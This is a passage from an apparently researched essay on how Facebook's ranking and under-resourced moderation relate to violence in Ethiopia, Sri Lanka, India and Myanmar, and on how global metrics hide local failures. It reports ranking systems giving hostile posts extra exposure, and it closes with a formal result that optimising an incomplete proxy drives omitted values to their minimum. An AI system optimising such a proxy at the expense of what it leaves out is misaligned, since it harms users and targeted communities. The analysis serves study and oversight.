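Meta asked the court to throw the case out. It argued that it had no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, that its moderation contract there had ended in March 2023, that the harm took place in another country, and that users had agreed to bring disputes in US courts. On 3 April 2025 the High Court refused. It held that allegations about moderation potentially linked to Kenya fell within its jurisdiction, and that the disputed facts should go to trial. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's summary of the case (2025), the questions the judge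 sent to a bench of at least three judges include whether a company can be liable when its AI systems amplify harmful content, and whether those systems discriminate between regions.

The court has not decided whether any of the allegations are true. But the case could get further than the Rohingya plaintiffs' case in the United States, because Section 230 does not bind Kenyan judges. If the court accepted the discrimination claim, giving some countries much weaker moderation could be unlawful in Kenya, even without proof that the ranking caused a killing.

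Meta appealed against the ruling on jurisdiction, and in October 2026 Dark said the Court of Appeal could decide "any day now". The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026. Gathimba said the day before that the judges would hear Meta's objections to new evidence the petitioners wanted to add. By early December there was no published account of the outcome or of the arguments Meta's lawyers had made. The truce that ended the Tigray war has since collapsed, so the petitioners' demand for more moderators now concerns present danger as well as past harm.

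### Sri Lanka: a group that grew by half a million

In February 2018, a video spread on Facebook that appeared to show a Muslim restaurant worker in the Sri Lankan town of Ampara admitting that he put sterilisation pills in food for customers from the country's mostly Buddhist Sinhalese majority. Taub and Fisher (2018), in the New York Times article *Where Countries Are Tinderboxes and Facebook Is a Match*, reported that the man spoke little Sinhala and had not understood the question. A mob beat him and wrecked the restaurant. In early March, after a Sinhalese truck driver died from a beating by Muslim men, crowds near the city of Kandy attacked Muslim homes, shops and mosques for several days. The government declared a state of emergency and blocked Facebook.

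Local groups had been reporting anti-Muslim posts long before this. Taub and Fisher describe users who reported direct calls to kill Muslims and were told the posts broke none of Facebook's specific rules. Sri Lankan officials said the company had only two people reviewing posts in Sinhala. As in Myanmar, users found the posts, but Facebook had hardly anyone who could read their reports.

Facebook later commissioned Article One, a human rights consultancy, to assess its role, and published the findings in May 2020. Article One concluded that hate speech and rumours on the platform may have led to violence, and that one Sri Lankan organisation had tried to raise the misuse of Facebook with the company as early as 2009. Facebook apologised for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted". It said it had since added reviewers and automated detection for Sinhala, and was reducing the reach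 of frequently reshared messages. That last measure changed the ranking, so the company had evidently decided that moderation alone was not enough.

Facebook's internal documents also describe a fault in its groups feature in Sri Lanka. Over three days, it allowed half a million people to be added automatically to a group that incited violence. Article One counted 4.4 million daily users in the country. Once in a group, people can start to see its posts in their feeds, so a fault like this can give incitement a large audience before the ranking system scores any posts.

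Facebook could also have caught this failure without knowing any Sinhala. A group that gains more than 160,000 members a day is suspicious in any language, and a simple limit on how fast groups can add people would have stopped it. The shortage of Sinhala speakers doesn't explain why the group could grow so fast, though it does explain why nobody removed its posts sooner.

### India: in the top tier, with missing classifiers

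India's moderation had some of the same gaps, even though India had more Facebook users than any other country and was in the top tier for election protection.

In February 2019 a Facebook researcher set up a test account to see what a new user in India would experience. For three weeks the account followed Facebook's recommendations about which groups to join, videos to watch and pages to explore, according to the New York Times article *In India, Facebook Grapples With an Amplified Version of Its Problems* (Frenkel and Alba, 2021). The account's feed filled with hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence. The researcher wrote that they had seen more images of dead people in those three weeks than in their entire life.

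Ten days after the researcher created the account, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police officers in Kashmir, which brought India and Pakistan close to war. Almost any Indian feed would have been angrier than usual that month. The researcher also accepted every recommendation, which few real users do, and had no second account for comparison. Facebook described the test as a single hypothetical account and said it had inspired more rigorous analysis and changes to the recommendations. The test shows that the software could lead someone to violent material without that person searching for it or having friends who shared it, but it can't show what a typical user saw.

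The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Services Are Used to Spread Religious Hatred in India* (Purnell and Horwitz, 2021) describes another internal study, in which Facebook researchers examined networks of Hindu nationalist accounts that posted anti-Muslim material. Some posts compared Muslims to pigs and dogs. The researchers wrote that much of this content was never flagged or acted on because the company lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. The study is undated and conflicts with Facebook's own account of its Indian classifiers.

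Hundreds of millions of people speak these two languages, so whichever account is right, a shortage of speakers or text can't explain weak detection in Hindi as it might in a small language. Frenkel and Alba reported that in 2021 Facebook's automated systems covered five of India's 22 official languages.

India was in the top tier, so it got war rooms and dashboards. But a dashboard shows only what classifiers and reviewers have already found, so it may show few problems, even when there are many, in a state where most people post in a language they don't cover. Extra attention to an election also does little for the months before and after it. Purnell and Horwitz describe an internal finding that inflammatory content in India rose to 300% above its earlier level in the months after December 2019, when protests began against a citizenship law that excluded Muslim migrants. In February 2020,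 a year with no national election, riots in Delhi killed 53 people, most of them Muslims.

Even when Facebook's staff found and understood dangerous posts, they could not always act on them. In an earlier Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook's Hate-Speech Rules Collide With Indian Politics* (2020), Purnell and Horwitz reported on T. Raja Singh, a politician from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) who had said that Rohingya immigrants should be shot. The employees who enforced Facebook's rules concluded that he should be banned as a dangerous individual. Ankhi Das, Facebook's head of public policy in India, opposed applying the hate speech rules to him and at least three other Hindu nationalists. According to current and former employees, Das told staff that punishing BJP politicians would damage the company's business in the country.

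Facebook said Das had raised concerns about the political consequences, but that these were not the only factor in its decision. It banned Singh in September 2020, about three weeks after the article appeared. The timing suggests publicity changed the outcome, as it seems to have done in Myanmar.

India therefore suggests that a large market can protect people from some kinds of neglect but also make a company reluctant to offend those in power. Facebook's commercial interests gave it strong reasons both to watch India closely and to avoid offending the governing party. Hiring more Hindi-speaking reviewers would have helped it find more posts like Singh's, but would not have given anyone the authority to remove them.

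Facebook has not published comparable response times for the three countries, so the last column of this table gives the clearest interval available for each.

| Country | Languages | Detection available | Warnings given | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and about 80 others | No Amharic or Oromo hate speech classifier in 2020; Amharic classifier in use by July 2021 | UN expert before the war; internal audit in June 2020 | 13 months from the audit to the first documented use of the Amharic classifier |
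| Sri Lanka | Sinhala, Tamil | Two Sinhala reviewers in 2018, according to officials | Local organisations from 2009 | 26 months from the riots to the published assessment and apology |
| India | 22 official languages, including Hindi and Bengali | Hate speech classifiers for Hindi from 2018 and Bengali from 2020, according to Facebook; staff reported that both were lacking | Test account in February 2019; internal studies | About two years from the test to Hindi and Bengali classifiers for violence and incitement |

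## Did the ranking cause violence? What the evidence shows

Hateful posts spread on Facebook before or during violence in Myanmar, Ethiopia, Sri Lanka and India. Blaming the ranking for some of that violence requires four claims, each harder to establish than the last.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Hateful posts were present | Dated copies of the posts |
| Ranking gave them extra exposure | Views in the ranked feed, compared with a baseline such as a chronological feed |
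| The exposure changed attitudes | Surveys of people whom researchers randomly assigned to see more or less of such content |
| Changed attitudes or coordination led to violence | Rates of attack in places or weeks that differ only in exposure |

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A feed might double the audience for a slur without making any reader more hostile, and readers might become more hostile without attacking anyone. Coordination matters because some violence can happen without anyone's attitude changing. For example, men who already wanted to kill Meareg Amare, the Ethiopian professor, only needed to learn where he lived.

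The posts themselves are enough to settle the claim about presence in all four countries. Testing the other claims requires comparisons, and researchers have made most of the best ones outside those countries.

### Attacks on refugees in Germany

For *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2019), Müller and Schwarz collected data on 3,335 incidents directed at refugees in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017. Most involved damage to refugees' housing, but 534 were assaults and 225 were cases of arson. To measure hatred online, they counted how many posts containing the word "refugee" appeared each week on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. To measure local exposure, they counted how many people in each of 4,466 municipalities had been active on that page.

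Attacks rose most in weeks with many hateful posts and in towns with many AfD Facebook users, as we would expect if Facebook helped turn hatred into attacks. When a week with many such posts followed a quiet one, the rise in attacks differed by 35% of the average attack rate between towns one standard deviation apart in AfD users. The AfD's share of the vote did not explain this. The result also held when the researchers measured Facebook use by counting people active on Nutella's German page.

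Towns with many AfD users could still differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure, so the researchers looked at what happened when people lost access to Facebook. During eight large Facebook outages, the extra attacks in high-use towns disappeared. The same happened during local internet outages, when attacks were 70% below average. If attacks had merely caused posts, an outage would have reduced the posts and left the attacks unchanged.

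The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for the 70% figure. Müller and Schwarz had 313 cases of a municipality with a severe internet outage in a given week. At the average rate, there would be about two attacks in 313 such weeks, so one attack more or fewer could change the estimate a great deal. To check whether chance could explain their main outage result, they generated 500 random sets of outages, and 97% of these gave a weaker result than the real outages.

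In 2017 Germany passed a law that allows fines of up to €50 million for platforms that fail to delete obviously illegal posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that the law reduced hate crimes against refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This is some of the best evidence that removing posts can prevent violence, but it comes from a rich country whose language Facebook could read.

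### Hate crimes in Russia

In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues point out another weakness in the weekly comparison in Germany. People who would have attacked refugees anyway may have chosen weeks when many people were talking about refugees. Bursztyn and colleagues avoided this problem by studying hate crimes in Russian cities over nine years.

They used an element of chance in how VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, first spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. Early members drew in friends and relatives back home, so cities that happened to send more of Durov's contemporaries to the university had more VK users for years. The researchers adjusted for the number of older and younger students from each city,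 in case some cities had more of the kind of people who attend that university and like social media.

A 10% increase in VK use raised hate crimes by 21.7% in cities where a nationalist party had done best in 2003, but had no effect where the party had done worst. The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people find others who already shared their hatred.

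VK also seems to have changed opinions. In 2018 the researchers gave more than 4,000 people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Some lists included a statement about disliking certain ethnic groups, so the researchers could estimate the share of people who agreed with it without anyone having to admit it. A 10% increase in VK use raised that share by 9.5%. But when the researchers asked directly, VK use had no significant effect on the answers. Studies that rely on direct questions may therefore miss hostility that people hide.

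### Access and ranking

Both studies provide fairly good evidence that social media can increase violence, but neither isolates the effect of the ranking. An outage takes away the feed along with groups, pages and private messages. If Facebook had shown Germans every post in chronological order, an outage would still have cut them off from the AfD's page. In Russia, the home towns of Durov's fellow students predict how many people used VK, but not the order in which VK showed them posts.

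A study of Facebook use can't show what the algorithm contributed. As Stray and colleagues note, it is hard to separate the effects of recommendations from what users themselves write, read and share. People often treat evidence about use as evidence about the algorithm. In *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'*, a commentary on the UN's Myanmar investigation, Irving argues that Facebook's algorithms promote hateful content and describes a study of Facebook use and anti-refugee violence in Germany as having made "similar findings".

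The ranking could do more harm than access to Facebook as a whole. If other parts of the platform make people friendlier, for example by putting them in touch with members of other groups, they would offset some of any harm from the ranking.

### Experiments that change the feed

To isolate the ranking's effect, researchers have to change the ranking while people keep using the platform. In the best-known attempt, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. On Facebook, these users saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs, so the usual ranking had been showing people more of them. Users with the chronological feed also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But the change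 had no significant effect on their political polarization or other key attitudes.

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment, which Guess and colleagues did not mention. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the same time. The emergency changes may therefore account for much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage. However, a surge in election misinformation could also have affected these figures, and Facebook has not published when it made most of the changes or what each one did.

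This criticism mainly concerns misinformation, but it also weakens the finding on attitudes. If Facebook had temporarily made its ranked feed milder, leaving that feed would have made less difference than usual.

General questions about attitudes may also miss the effects of ranking changes. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no measurable effect on users' well-being. It recommended asking people about specific experiences instead.

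An experiment on X, which Gauthier and colleagues published in 2026, suggests another reason why turning the ranking off might show no effect. About a quarter of the 4,965 participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Participants who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not shift the other way. The researchers found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after the ranking was off. An experiment that only turns the ranking off, like the one on Facebook, would miss this lasting effect.

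Neither switch changed how much people disliked the other party. That dislike is closer to ethnic hatred than opinions about inflation are. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) did find a change in dislike, probably because the experiment specifically altered exposure to hostile posts. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and posts with at least four were counted as hostile.

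| Change for one week | Warmth towards the other party, 0–100 scale | Anger while scrolling, 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down the feed | +2.1 | −5.1 |
| Hostile posts added at random positions in the feed | −2.5 | +5.1 |

The researchers estimate that a two-degree shift in warmth equals about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The uncertainty range for each change in warmth comes close to including zero, and the effect on anger did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Still, the experiment is good evidence that seeing hostile posts changes how people feel. It does not show how many hostile posts X's own ranking adds, because the researchers chose which posts to move. Moving the posts also had no significant effect on how much people used X.

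These experiments measure average effects, but a few people commit most violence. Suppose a feed makes one person in a thousand willing to join a mob. In a town of 50,000, that is 50 people, enough to burn down a street. An experiment with 500 people in each group would probably include no one affected in this way.

### A random feed in India

The feed experiment most relevant to the countries in question comes from India. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a video platform similar to TikTok, which has about 200 million users and is given the pseudonym TipTop. Its ranking is designed to increase the time people spend there. The platform replaced the ranked feed with random posts for two million randomly chosen users, while six million others kept the usual feed. To find attacks on India's Muslim minority, Kalra labeled political posts toxic if an automated tool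 scored them as abusive.

Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, or about 14 instead of 19. Part of this drop came from watching less, since they also saw 14% fewer posts of all kinds. Toxic posts fell from roughly 7.7% to 6.5% of everything they saw, so the ranking gave these posts extra exposure, but not a huge amount on average.

The effect varied widely between users. People who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment saw 49% fewer of them, while those who had seen the least saw 13 toxic posts instead of 10. The ranking had been increasing the first group's exposure to toxic posts and reducing the second group's.

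After the experiment, a survey found no detectable difference between the two groups' political attitudes, and it was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points. Users with the random feed shared fewer toxic posts overall, but were 18% more likely to share the ones they saw. Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes drove most of their behaviour. However, five fewer toxic posts in a month is a small change, and because the experiment took place in a calm period, it can't show what the same ranking would do during a riot.

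The experiment also shows why a company might keep the ranking anyway. Time on the platform fell by 35%, and the heaviest consumers of toxic posts reported spending more time on other apps.

### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia

If Facebook makes ethnic groups hate each other, people who leave it should become less hostile. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) expected to find this in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where a war between ethnic groups ended in 1995. They randomly divided 556 Facebook users into two groups and asked one group to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide.

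The people who left Facebook thought worse of other ethnic groups than those who stayed. The effect was concentrated in places where nearly everyone belonged to the same group, possibly because people there had little contact with other groups offline.

Three of the researchers repeated the experiment in Cyprus and found no overall effect (*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, 2023), so the Bosnian result may not hold elsewhere. Both experiments tested the effect of access to Facebook rather than the effect of its ranking, and neither took place during mass violence. But they give reason to doubt that Facebook makes ethnic hostility worse wherever people use it.

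### Studies inside Myanmar

In 2018, Samet, Arriola and Matanock surveyed a representative sample of 4,280 people across Myanmar (*Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant*, 2025). They asked whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of another ethnicity or religion. Facebook users were less intolerant than non-users, and frequent users were no more intolerant than less frequent ones.

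This is evidence against the idea that Facebook turned a tolerant country into an intolerant one, but it can't show how Facebook affected its users. Users were younger, more urban and better educated, as Samet and colleagues point out, and might have been even more tolerant without Facebook. Answers to questions about neighbours and marriage also don't show who would support an army burning villages.

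*When Facebook Is the Internet*, a 2021 working paper, uses mobile phone coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook, because most people in Myanmar go online by phone and mainly through Facebook. Places with coverage were no more likely to have ethnic conflict, and their conflicts were no more intense. The one exception was variation related to the Rohingya crisis, the case that matters most here. Coverage also brings phone calls and other apps, so even a clear link would not have isolated the effect of Facebook, let alone that of its ranking.

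### Explanations that don't need a ranked feed

Myanmar's army did most of the killing of Rohingya, and soldiers under orders don't need a Facebook feed to know whom to attack. Samet and colleagues note that the army had carried out similar campaigns in 1978 and 1991–92, and violence between Buddhists and Rohingya broke out in Rakhine State in 2012, when few people in the country were online. Facebook could still have helped the army by making the public more willing to accept the killing, but the army's covert pages would have done this even if the ranking had not promoted them.

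Political and religious movements also organised hatred offline. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* describes a formal Buddhist nationalist movement that grew in Myanmar at the same time as Facebook. According to *Dangerous Speech, Anti-Muslim Violence, and Facebook in Myanmar*, the people who spread dangerous messages there were often highly regarded. A respected monk's followers might believe a rumour he shared wherever it appeared in their feeds.

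The effect of the spread of phones is harder to separate from that of Facebook. About 0.25% of Myanmar's population used the internet in 2010. By 2016 more than a quarter did, and nearly all of them used Facebook. Over the same years the country moved away from military rule, and people gained more freedom to speak and organise. Any increase in violence could reflect phones, political change or Facebook, and comparing the years before and after cannot separate their effects.

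Violence can also cause hateful posts. *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* (2018) examined more than 150 million messages on Twitter and Reddit over 19 months and found that extremist attacks tended to lead to more messages advocating violence. A rise in anti-Rohingya posts after the armed group's attacks of August 2017 would be partly a reaction to them. Such posts can still contribute to further violence.

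WhatsApp is the clearest case of rumours linked to killings without a ranked feed. In 2017 and 2018, mobs in India killed dozens of people after rumours about child kidnappers spread, often through WhatsApp. The app, which Facebook also owns, shows the messages in a chat in the order people send them. Users forwarded the rumours themselves, often to people who trusted the sender. In 2018 the company responded by limiting how many chats users in India could forward a message to at once, much as Facebook staff wanted to slow down reshares.

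So ranking is not necessary for a rumour to spread and end in a killing. But the comparison doesn't rule out that Facebook's ranking contributed to violence, because a ranked feed can supply the rumours that people forward. Kalra notes that TipTop's users typically share its posts on other platforms such as WhatsApp. A rumour could gain its first audience from a ranking system and then reach the attackers in a private chat, where nobody outside could trace it.

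### Why the evidence is weakest where the harm was worst

The German study depended on detailed public records of attacks and on outages that happened for technical reasons. In Ethiopia and Sri Lanka, governments cut the internet or blocked Facebook because violence had already started, so comparing the violence before and after would mix the effect of the block with the effect of whatever prompted it.

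The American experiments depended on tools that work badly in Myanmar. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people through online survey companies and reordered their feeds with a desktop browser extension. Most people in Myanmar use Facebook through a phone app, where a browser extension can't reorder posts. The researchers also needed a language model that could recognise hostility about as well as trained people, and a model that does this in English may fail in Burmese.

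Outsiders can't make up for this with Facebook's own records. According to Irving, the UN mission on Myanmar regretted that the company would not provide data about the spread of hate speech there. Access has since worsened in some respects. Bagchi and colleagues used a dataset that Facebook, as of September 2024, had not updated since 2022. Human Rights Myanmar abandoned its attempt to measure amplification, which suggests that local groups still face the same obstacle.

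There are also few local researchers to do the work. They would need to read the language and ask about armies or militias without endangering themselves or the people they interview. Deliberately showing more incitement to people in a war zone would be unethical. Showing them less would be easier to justify, and Facebook could have run that experiment itself, since it routinely tests such changes.

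### Which claims hold, and where

| Claim | Where the evidence is good | Where it is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts were present | Myanmar, Ethiopia, Sri Lanka, India | None of these four |
| Ranking gave them extra exposure | United States; one video platform in India | Myanmar, Ethiopia and Sri Lanka, where nobody has published a measurement |
| Exposure changed attitudes | United States, for small and short-term effects | India, where one experiment found no change; Myanmar, which has only correlations |
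| Changed attitudes or coordination led to violence | Germany and Russia, for access to social media | Everywhere, for ranking |

No published study shows that ranking caused violence in any country. Ranking probably contributed in some places, since ranked feeds have given hostile posts extra exposure and access to social media has increased hate crimes. But this inference combines evidence on hostile posts from American feeds with evidence on hate crimes from German and Russian towns, and assumes that both apply in Rakhine or Tigray.

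The case against Facebook's moderation depends less on evidence about the effects of ranking. A company that leaves up a death threat after repeated reports has failed, however many people its software showed the threat to. Evidence from the German law also suggests that removing such posts can reduce attacks.

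## How overall averages hide a local failure, and how to measure it

In October 2021, almost a year into Ethiopia's civil war, Rosen reported that hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05% of content views on Facebook worldwide. The figure may well have been right, but Ethiopia's seven million users were about 0.25% of Facebook's total. If they viewed as much content as other users, a tenfold rise in hate speech there, from 0.1% to 1% of views, would have added about 0.002 percentage points to the global average.

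### A model with two slices

Suppose each slice of a platform has a share of all views *w*, a harm rate *h* (the share of its views that go to harmful posts) and a detection rate *d* (the share of that harm that oversight finds). Then:

**true average harm = sum of (w × h)**

**harm counted through detections = sum of (w × h × d)**

In this invented example, slice A is most of the platform and slice B is one small language.

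| Slice | Share of views | Harm rate before | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| B | 1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| **Whole platform** | **100%** | **0.101%** | **0.089%** |

The average falls by 12% while harm in B grows fivefold. B's rate could have grown almost elevenfold, to 2.18%, before the average stopped falling.

Counting only the harm that oversight finds makes B look better still. Suppose that moderators and software find half the harm in A and 2% of it in B. After the change, they find harm in 0.04% of A's views and 0.02% of B's. B's measured harm rate is then half of A's, even though its true rate is more than twelve times as high. If they found nothing in B, its measured rate would be zero, however high its true rate. A company that sent new reviewers wherever it found the most harm would send them to A, and B's detection rate would stay low.

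### Prevalence

Facebook's 0.05% measured *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule, rather than the number of detections. Kantor (2020) explained in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* that Facebook samples the content people have seen and has reviewers in different languages and regions label the hate speech. From July to September 2020, they found it in 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views. Facebook counts views because a post can reach a huge audience within hours or stay up for years with few readers.

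Facebook (2019) said it used prevalence partly because a random sample can include harmful posts that no classifier flagged and no user reported. In the model's terms, prevalence estimates the sum of *w* × *h*, so a low detection rate does not hide harm. Prevalence still masked harm in small languages, because it was an average. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* relayed the criticism that prevalence can mask harm because Facebook's automated systems are unreliable in languages other than English, but that explanation does not fit the method Kantor described, in which people labelled the sample.

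A prevalence estimate also depends on reviewers recognising violating content. In the last quarter of 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the apparent rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. If these changes can raise the nudity figure by about half, they could matter even more for hate speech in a language with few experienced reviewers.

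Engadget's criticism may yet become correct. Meta said in the same document, published in March 2026, that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. A model that fails to recognise incitement in Amharic could then miss the same post both when moderating the feed and when measuring how well moderation works.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest already measures prevalence with AI. Software helps choose which views to sample, and a language model labels them. This makes frequent measurement affordable, because violations are rare and a purely random sample consists mostly of harmless posts. Weighting can correct for the uneven sampling, but not for wrong labels. And even with weighting,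 if the software gives low scores to dangerous posts in some language, few of them will enter the sample and the estimate for that language will be very noisy.

Prevalence also gives every view the same weight, which better sampling would not fix. A slur that 10,000 people scroll past counts 200 times as much as a post that gives a professor's home address to 50 people in his town.

### How much a clean sample rules out

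Suppose reviewers check *n* random views from a slice and find no harm. If the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time, we solve:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. After a clean sample of *n* items, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

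A random sample of 10,000 views from the platform in the example contains about 100 from slice B. Even if all 100 are harmless, B's harm rate could still be 3%, more than thirty times the platform's average. After B's harm rate grew fivefold to 1%, 100 views would still have a 37% chance of containing no harm. Finding one harmful view would not prove that the rate had risen, since there was already an 18% chance of finding at least one at the old rate.

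Sampling each slice separately solves this problem. In 3,000 views from B, reviewers would expect about 6 harmful ones at the old rate and 30 at the new one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If they found none, they could rule out rates above about 0.1%. Getting 3,000 views from B through a random sample of the whole platform would take 300,000 views. The company could still calculate its overall average by multiplying each slice's rate by its share of views and adding up the results.

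For the roughly 110 languages in Facebook's menus in 2021, this would have meant labelling 330,000 views. At a minute each, that is 5,500 hours, or 22,000 hours a year if Facebook did it every quarter. The yearly total would have been less than 1% of the time the company spent on misinformation in 2020.

Finding qualified people is harder. Labelling 3,000 views takes one person 50 hours, so Facebook's only Burmese-speaking moderator in 2014 would have had to stop reading reports for more than a week to do it. The work also multiplies if the company wants figures by region as well as language, or every week during a crisis.

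Facebook may already have had enough labels to publish figures for some languages. If its range of 0.10–0.11% was a 95% confidence interval from a simple random sample, Facebook needed about 1.6 million labelled views, and a language with 1% of views would have had about 16,000 of them. A more efficient method would have needed fewer, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### The proactive rate

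Meta also publishes a *proactive rate*, the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) gives the formula:

**proactive rate = content found and acted on before a user report ÷ all content acted on**

Content that Meta missed appears nowhere in this formula. The table compares two imaginary languages with 1,000 harmful posts each.

| | Language X | Language Y |
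|---|---|---|
| Found by software first | 600 | 19 |
| Found through user reports | 200 | 1 |
| Missed | 200 | 980 |
| **Detection rate** | **80%** | **2%** |
| **Proactive rate** | **75%** | **95%** |

Moderation in Y is far worse, but Y has the higher proactive rate because almost none of its users' reports succeed.

Meta acknowledges on its page that the proactive rate leaves out violations the company failed to detect, and that the rate might fall if user reporting improved. Rosen made the same point about hate speech, for which the rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97%. That rise is compatible with the internal estimate that Facebook removed only 3–5% of hate speech. If Facebook removed 4% and its software found 97% of that, the software found less than 4% of all the hate speech on the platform.

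Meta still offers the proactive rate when asked how much harm there is. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the prevalence of misinformation, Meta (2026) answered that it could not give figures in the same way as for content that breaks its rules. It suggested looking at fake accounts, among other things, and said it had found 99.9% of the 1.1 billion it acted on in the last quarter of 2025 before users reported them. That percentage doesn't depend on how many fake accounts Meta missed.

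Even a trend in the proactive rate can mislead, because Meta has changed how it counts user reports. According to its *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), when users reported a post, Meta used to count the comments under it as reported too. It stopped doing so in 2023, and the proactive rate rose for several types of violation.

### What Meta publishes by country or language

Outsiders have checked Meta's figures. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) summarises an advisory group's view that prevalence, the proactive rate and the amount of content acted on were reasonable measures. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes the auditing firm EY's opinion that the figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated according to Meta's criteria. This is decent evidence that Meta calculated its averages honestly, but those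 averages can still hide a failure in one country, such as Ethiopia.

Meta breaks its main figures down by app and type of violation. *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an outside dataset compiled from these figures, lists each value by app, policy area, measure and quarter, but not by country or language. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026 "due to real world events". Those events presumably happened in particular countries, but a global figure can't show which users saw more of this content.

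According to the same report, about 91% of Meta's enforcement actions on Facebook were correct, a measure called precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this as a global estimate from samples in multiple languages.

Meta does publish one measure of accuracy by language, because of the European Union's Digital Services Act. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the share of automated actions on content that Facebook later reversed, for 24 EU languages. In the first half of 2025 this ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall rate was 4.1%, lower than in any of the languages. It also covers Instagram, and probably includes a lot of material with no language, such as images and fake accounts. Someone who relied on the overall rate would therefore underestimate the reversal rate in every EU language.

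These reversals are evidence of wrongful removals, but they don't measure how many harmful posts stayed up. A low reversal rate could mean that the software is accurate or that few people appeal. The table covers only EU languages, so it has no figures for Burmese or Amharic.

The Oversight Board has recommended that Meta publish more data, including restrictions on accounts and pages by region and country. In its update on the second half of 2025, Meta marked this recommendation as complete, although the reports it cited cover only the EU. The Board also wanted figures on programmes that delay enforcement to avoid mistakes, including how often harmful posts wrongly stay up and how long decisions take in each country and language. Meta replied that it was still validating its data and would then decide what to share.

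### Why an omitted language might get worse

Nothing so far explains why the harm in slice B has grown. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, optimising a proxy worsens whatever the proxy leaves out.

In their model, the world has *L* attributes, *s*₁ to *s*_L, that a person values. The person's utility *U*(*s*) increases with each attribute, but limited resources allow only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. *C* also increases with each attribute, so once resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute *k* has a lowest possible value *b*ₖ. The system receives a proxy that increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest, and it raises the proxy as far as it can.

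Their first result is that if the system settles in a final state, then in that state:

**sₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k**

A system that leaves an omitted attribute above its minimum has not finished optimising, because it could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

The main theorem assumes that for every level *u*, the possible states with *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. Then for any *u*, however low, fully optimising an incomplete proxy leaves the person with total utility of *u* or less, provided that an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This guarantee holds only if the assumption does. The claim that utility falls "without limit" therefore depends on how bad the omitted attribute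 can get.

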